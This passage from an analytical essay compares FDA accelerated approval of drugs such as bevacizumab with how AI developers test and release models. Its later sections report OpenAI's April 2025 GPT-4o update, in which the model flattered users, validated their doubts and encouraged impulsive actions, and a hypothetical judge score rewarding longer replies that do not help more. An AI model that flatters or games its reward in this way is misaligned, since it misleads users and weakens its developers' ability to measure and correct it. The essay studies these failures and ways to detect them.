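In July 2010 the advisers voted 12 to 1 to remove the indication, and in December the FDA proposed to do so. About 17,000 women were taking bevacizumab for breast cancer at the time. Genentech appealed, and the agency held a two-day public hearing in June 2011. Most of the roughly 450 written submissions supported keeping the approval, and several women who testified credited the drug with their survival. One witness replied that other women had suffered severe bleeding, and that "those people don't come to testify". Pazdur wrote in his memo that the women had taken bevacizumab together with chemotherapy, so nobody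 could tell from an individual recovery which drug had worked.

The FDA withdrew its approval of bevacizumab for breast cancer in November 2011, three years and nine months after granting it. Doctors could still prescribe the drug for breast cancer because it remained on sale for other cancers. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, said it would continue to pay. But in a sample of 122 cancer practices, use of the drug for breast cancer had already fallen by 63% just before the withdrawal.

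People ICER interviewed often cited bevacizumab as an example of the programme working as intended. The programme did remove an indication for which the drug's benefits no longer seemed to justify its harms. But the FDA had been willing to keep the approval if the new trials showed either longer survival or a gain in progression-free survival as large as the one in E2100. With a second gain of that size, bevacizumab could have kept the indication without any evidence that women lived longer or felt better.

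### Stronger powers and a way around them

Congress strengthened the programme in late 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and can withdraw an approval through a faster procedure. Companies must report on their trials about every 180 days instead of once a year.

The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) explains how the agency intends to use the first of these powers. A trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, the company's progress and plans make timely completion likely, and patients have begun to enrol. Once a drug is on sale, few patients will accept a chance of getting a placebo instead. If this problem looks severe, the FDA may require full enrolment before approval.

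The faster procedure seems to work. Companies have contested only three proposed withdrawals. Withdrawing bevacizumab took 11 months, and withdrawing Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, took 30. Under the new procedure, the myeloma drug Pepaxto was off the market in seven months. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 25 withdrawn cancer approvals since 2021, compared with six from 1999 to 2021. Companies gave up most of them voluntarily at the FDA's request.

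Even with its new powers, the FDA still has to decide how to respond to a disappointing result. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In its confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that chance could explain. The FDA still converted the accelerated approval to full approval for patients who could walk, citing better results on secondary measures such as the time taken to stand up. It also granted accelerated approval for patients who couldn't walk. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded a halt to shipments, then allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk.

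Rare diseases make confirmation even harder. Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that weakens the heart, affects fewer than 150 people in the United States. The small company that won accelerated approval for a treatment in 2025 had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial with proceeds from the approval. In such cases, the FDA may waive the requirement to start the confirmatory trial early. Jensen (2026) reports in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* that the agency also announced a new plan for reviewing these drugs in October 2026.

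A company does not have to run a later trial to verify a drug's benefit if the FDA grants regular approval based on a surrogate from the start. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, describes a JAMA study by Brian Shkabari and colleagues of 385 approvals of adult cancer drugs between 2006 and 2025. Only a little over a quarter were accelerated, and in recent years most approvals based on surrogates were regular.

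| Main basis for approval | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 40% | 18.7% |
| Progression-free survival | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Share of patients whose tumours shrank | 10% | 42.6% |

Tumour shrinkage is less closely related to survival than progression-free survival is, so the evidence behind new approvals has weakened. Stricter rules for accelerated approval may give companies another reason to seek regular approval, though the study doesn't show this. The FDA's draft advice is to check that cancer drugs don't shorten lives, but this wouldn't restore the duty to confirm a benefit.

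### The case for speed and the case for proof

The best argument for accelerated approval is that some patients would have died waiting for a drug without it. Merck estimates that the programme made its cancer drug pembrolizumab available about three years sooner. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that early access to cancer drugs had given people on Medicare about 76,000 more years of life by the end of 2022. About 179,000 of them received the drugs between accelerated approval and the FDA's final decision, or the end of 2020.

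Supporters of stricter proof can also cite the same study. Three of the 90 indications produced 68% of the gain. More than half the patients took drugs for indications with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% took drugs for indications that the FDA or the company later withdrew. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. For breast cancer indications, the figure was $4.5 million.

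These estimates come from a model that extrapolates survival from published trials. When Naci and colleagues couldn't tell which indication a patient was being treated for, they assumed it was the one with a survival benefit, which makes the programme look better. But a trial can miss a real benefit if patients in the control group switch to the new drug when their cancer progresses.

The concentration of benefits in three indications is a strong reason to find out quickly which of the other treatments are worth taking. It does not by itself justify ending early access, because nobody knew in advance which three indications would matter most. Critics mostly object to what happens after approval. Edward Cliff, one of the JAMA researchers, told the American Association for Cancer Research that the FDA gives up "significant leverage" when it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one,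 because further trials become harder to enforce and drugs harder to withdraw (*Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, 2024).

Requiring trials to enrol patients before approval reduces the conflict between giving patients the drug early and keeping a control group. But this works only if the trial measures something closer to the patient outcome than the original surrogate is.

### Losing sight of the outcome

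Ralph D'Agostino, one of the advisers who considered bevacizumab in 2007, warned that if progression-free survival became a standard basis for approval, solid data on survival would become hard or impossible to get. Schultzberg identifies the same problem in AI products. Once a company adopts the release rule, it stops measuring outcomes for both the high-scoring changes it releases and the low-scoring ones it rejects.

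Suppose the customer-support company makes 200 changes a year. Under the earlier figures, it releases about 28 without a test, rejects 12 and tests 160. Then the judge begins to favour longer replies, and most of the changes with very high scores lengthen the replies without solving more problems. The results of the 160 tests may look the same as the year before, so the company has no sign that its untested releases have stopped helping customers.

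Schultzberg's remedy is to still run an A/B test on a random sample of the changes that the rule would release. The sample has to be random because a team that audits only the changes it doubts learns little about the rest. Auditing some rejected changes as well would show whether the score has begun to penalise useful ones.

In this example, the untested releases should raise the share of problems solved by an average of 0.38 percentage points. If the company audits a quarter of them, it gets seven tests a year, enough to estimate that average to within about 0.27 points. Seven tests would usually reveal a complete loss of the benefit, but reliably detecting that the benefit had halved would take about 30, more than the number of untested releases in a year. The company could combine several years of audits, but the relation might change again in the meantime.

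The FDA's requirement is more demanding than an audit because every drug with accelerated approval needs a confirmatory trial. Auditors test a sample of releases and assume that the others are similar. Sampling is reasonable for small changes to a support agent, but not for a new model that will give medical advice to millions of people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a release that went wrong even though it had tested the model on users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, or too focused on pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

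Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. It describes these offline evaluations as a proxy for how useful the model is to people. The results generally looked good. A small A/B test, which recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model, also went well.

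None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive figures and later called this the wrong decision.

In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that separates the causes. The case isn't direct evidence about rubric rewards, because the added reward came from users rather than from a judge with a rubric, but it does show that a reward can change a model's behavior in ways that the release tests don't cover.

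The A/B test couldn't correct this, because a thumbs-up is also a surrogate. Someone may enjoy being told that a reckless plan is brilliant and regret following it a month later. The training and the test both relied on the user's immediate approval, so neither would catch that regret. Schultzberg's random audits would have missed the problem too if they had used the same ratings as the outcome. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the case, OpenAI admits to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

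OpenAI reversed the update quickly. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said it would block a release over problems with behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to give expert testers' impressions more weight. These commitments would probably have stopped the April update. But they mostly cover a model's behaviour before release, and don't require the company to find out later what happened to people who followed its advice.

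### Comparing the two withdrawals

| | Bevacizumab for breast cancer | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to check | Genentech, as a legal condition of approval | OpenAI, under its own release process |
| When the problem became clear | About two and a half years after approval | Two days after the full release |
| Whether the harm could be undone | Not for women with serious side effects | The model could be replaced, but not what users had done on its advice |
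| Who decided on withdrawal | The FDA, over Genentech's objection | OpenAI |

OpenAI could replace the model for all its users within about a day, while bevacizumab remained available to breast cancer patients even after the FDA's decision. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can't replace the model for every user, because it can't recall the copies.

OpenAI saw the problem quickly because sycophancy is visible in the model's answers. If the update had made the model slightly worse at recognising when a headache needs urgent care, a weekend of monitoring would probably not have revealed it. That harm would appear in hospital records, which a chatbot company doesn't normally see.

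The bevacizumab case also had a check that didn't depend on the seller's judgement. Genentech stood to lose nearly $1 billion in sales and fought the withdrawal for almost a year, but the FDA could overrule it. OpenAI's interests matched its users' once the problem was obvious. They may diverge when a model is popular and the evidence of harm is uncertain, as many patients and doctors thought it was for bevacizumab.

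AI developers could easily adopt the FDA's idea of starting the confirmatory trial before approval. A company would keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old model for several months and compare their outcomes with those of users on the new one. It has to set this up before the full release, because afterward no one would be left on the old model. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so one in a thousand would have been a comparison group of 500,000. The company would still need a better measure of outcomes than a thumbs-up, such as asking people three months later whether they had followed the advice and how it had turned out.

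For slower outcomes, even a well-planned comparison may finish too late to protect the model's users. The FDA's confirmatory trials take about three years, and the drug does not change in that time. Most AI developers will have replaced a model several times by then. The result would mainly help them judge whether to trust the scores used to release that model when they release later ones.
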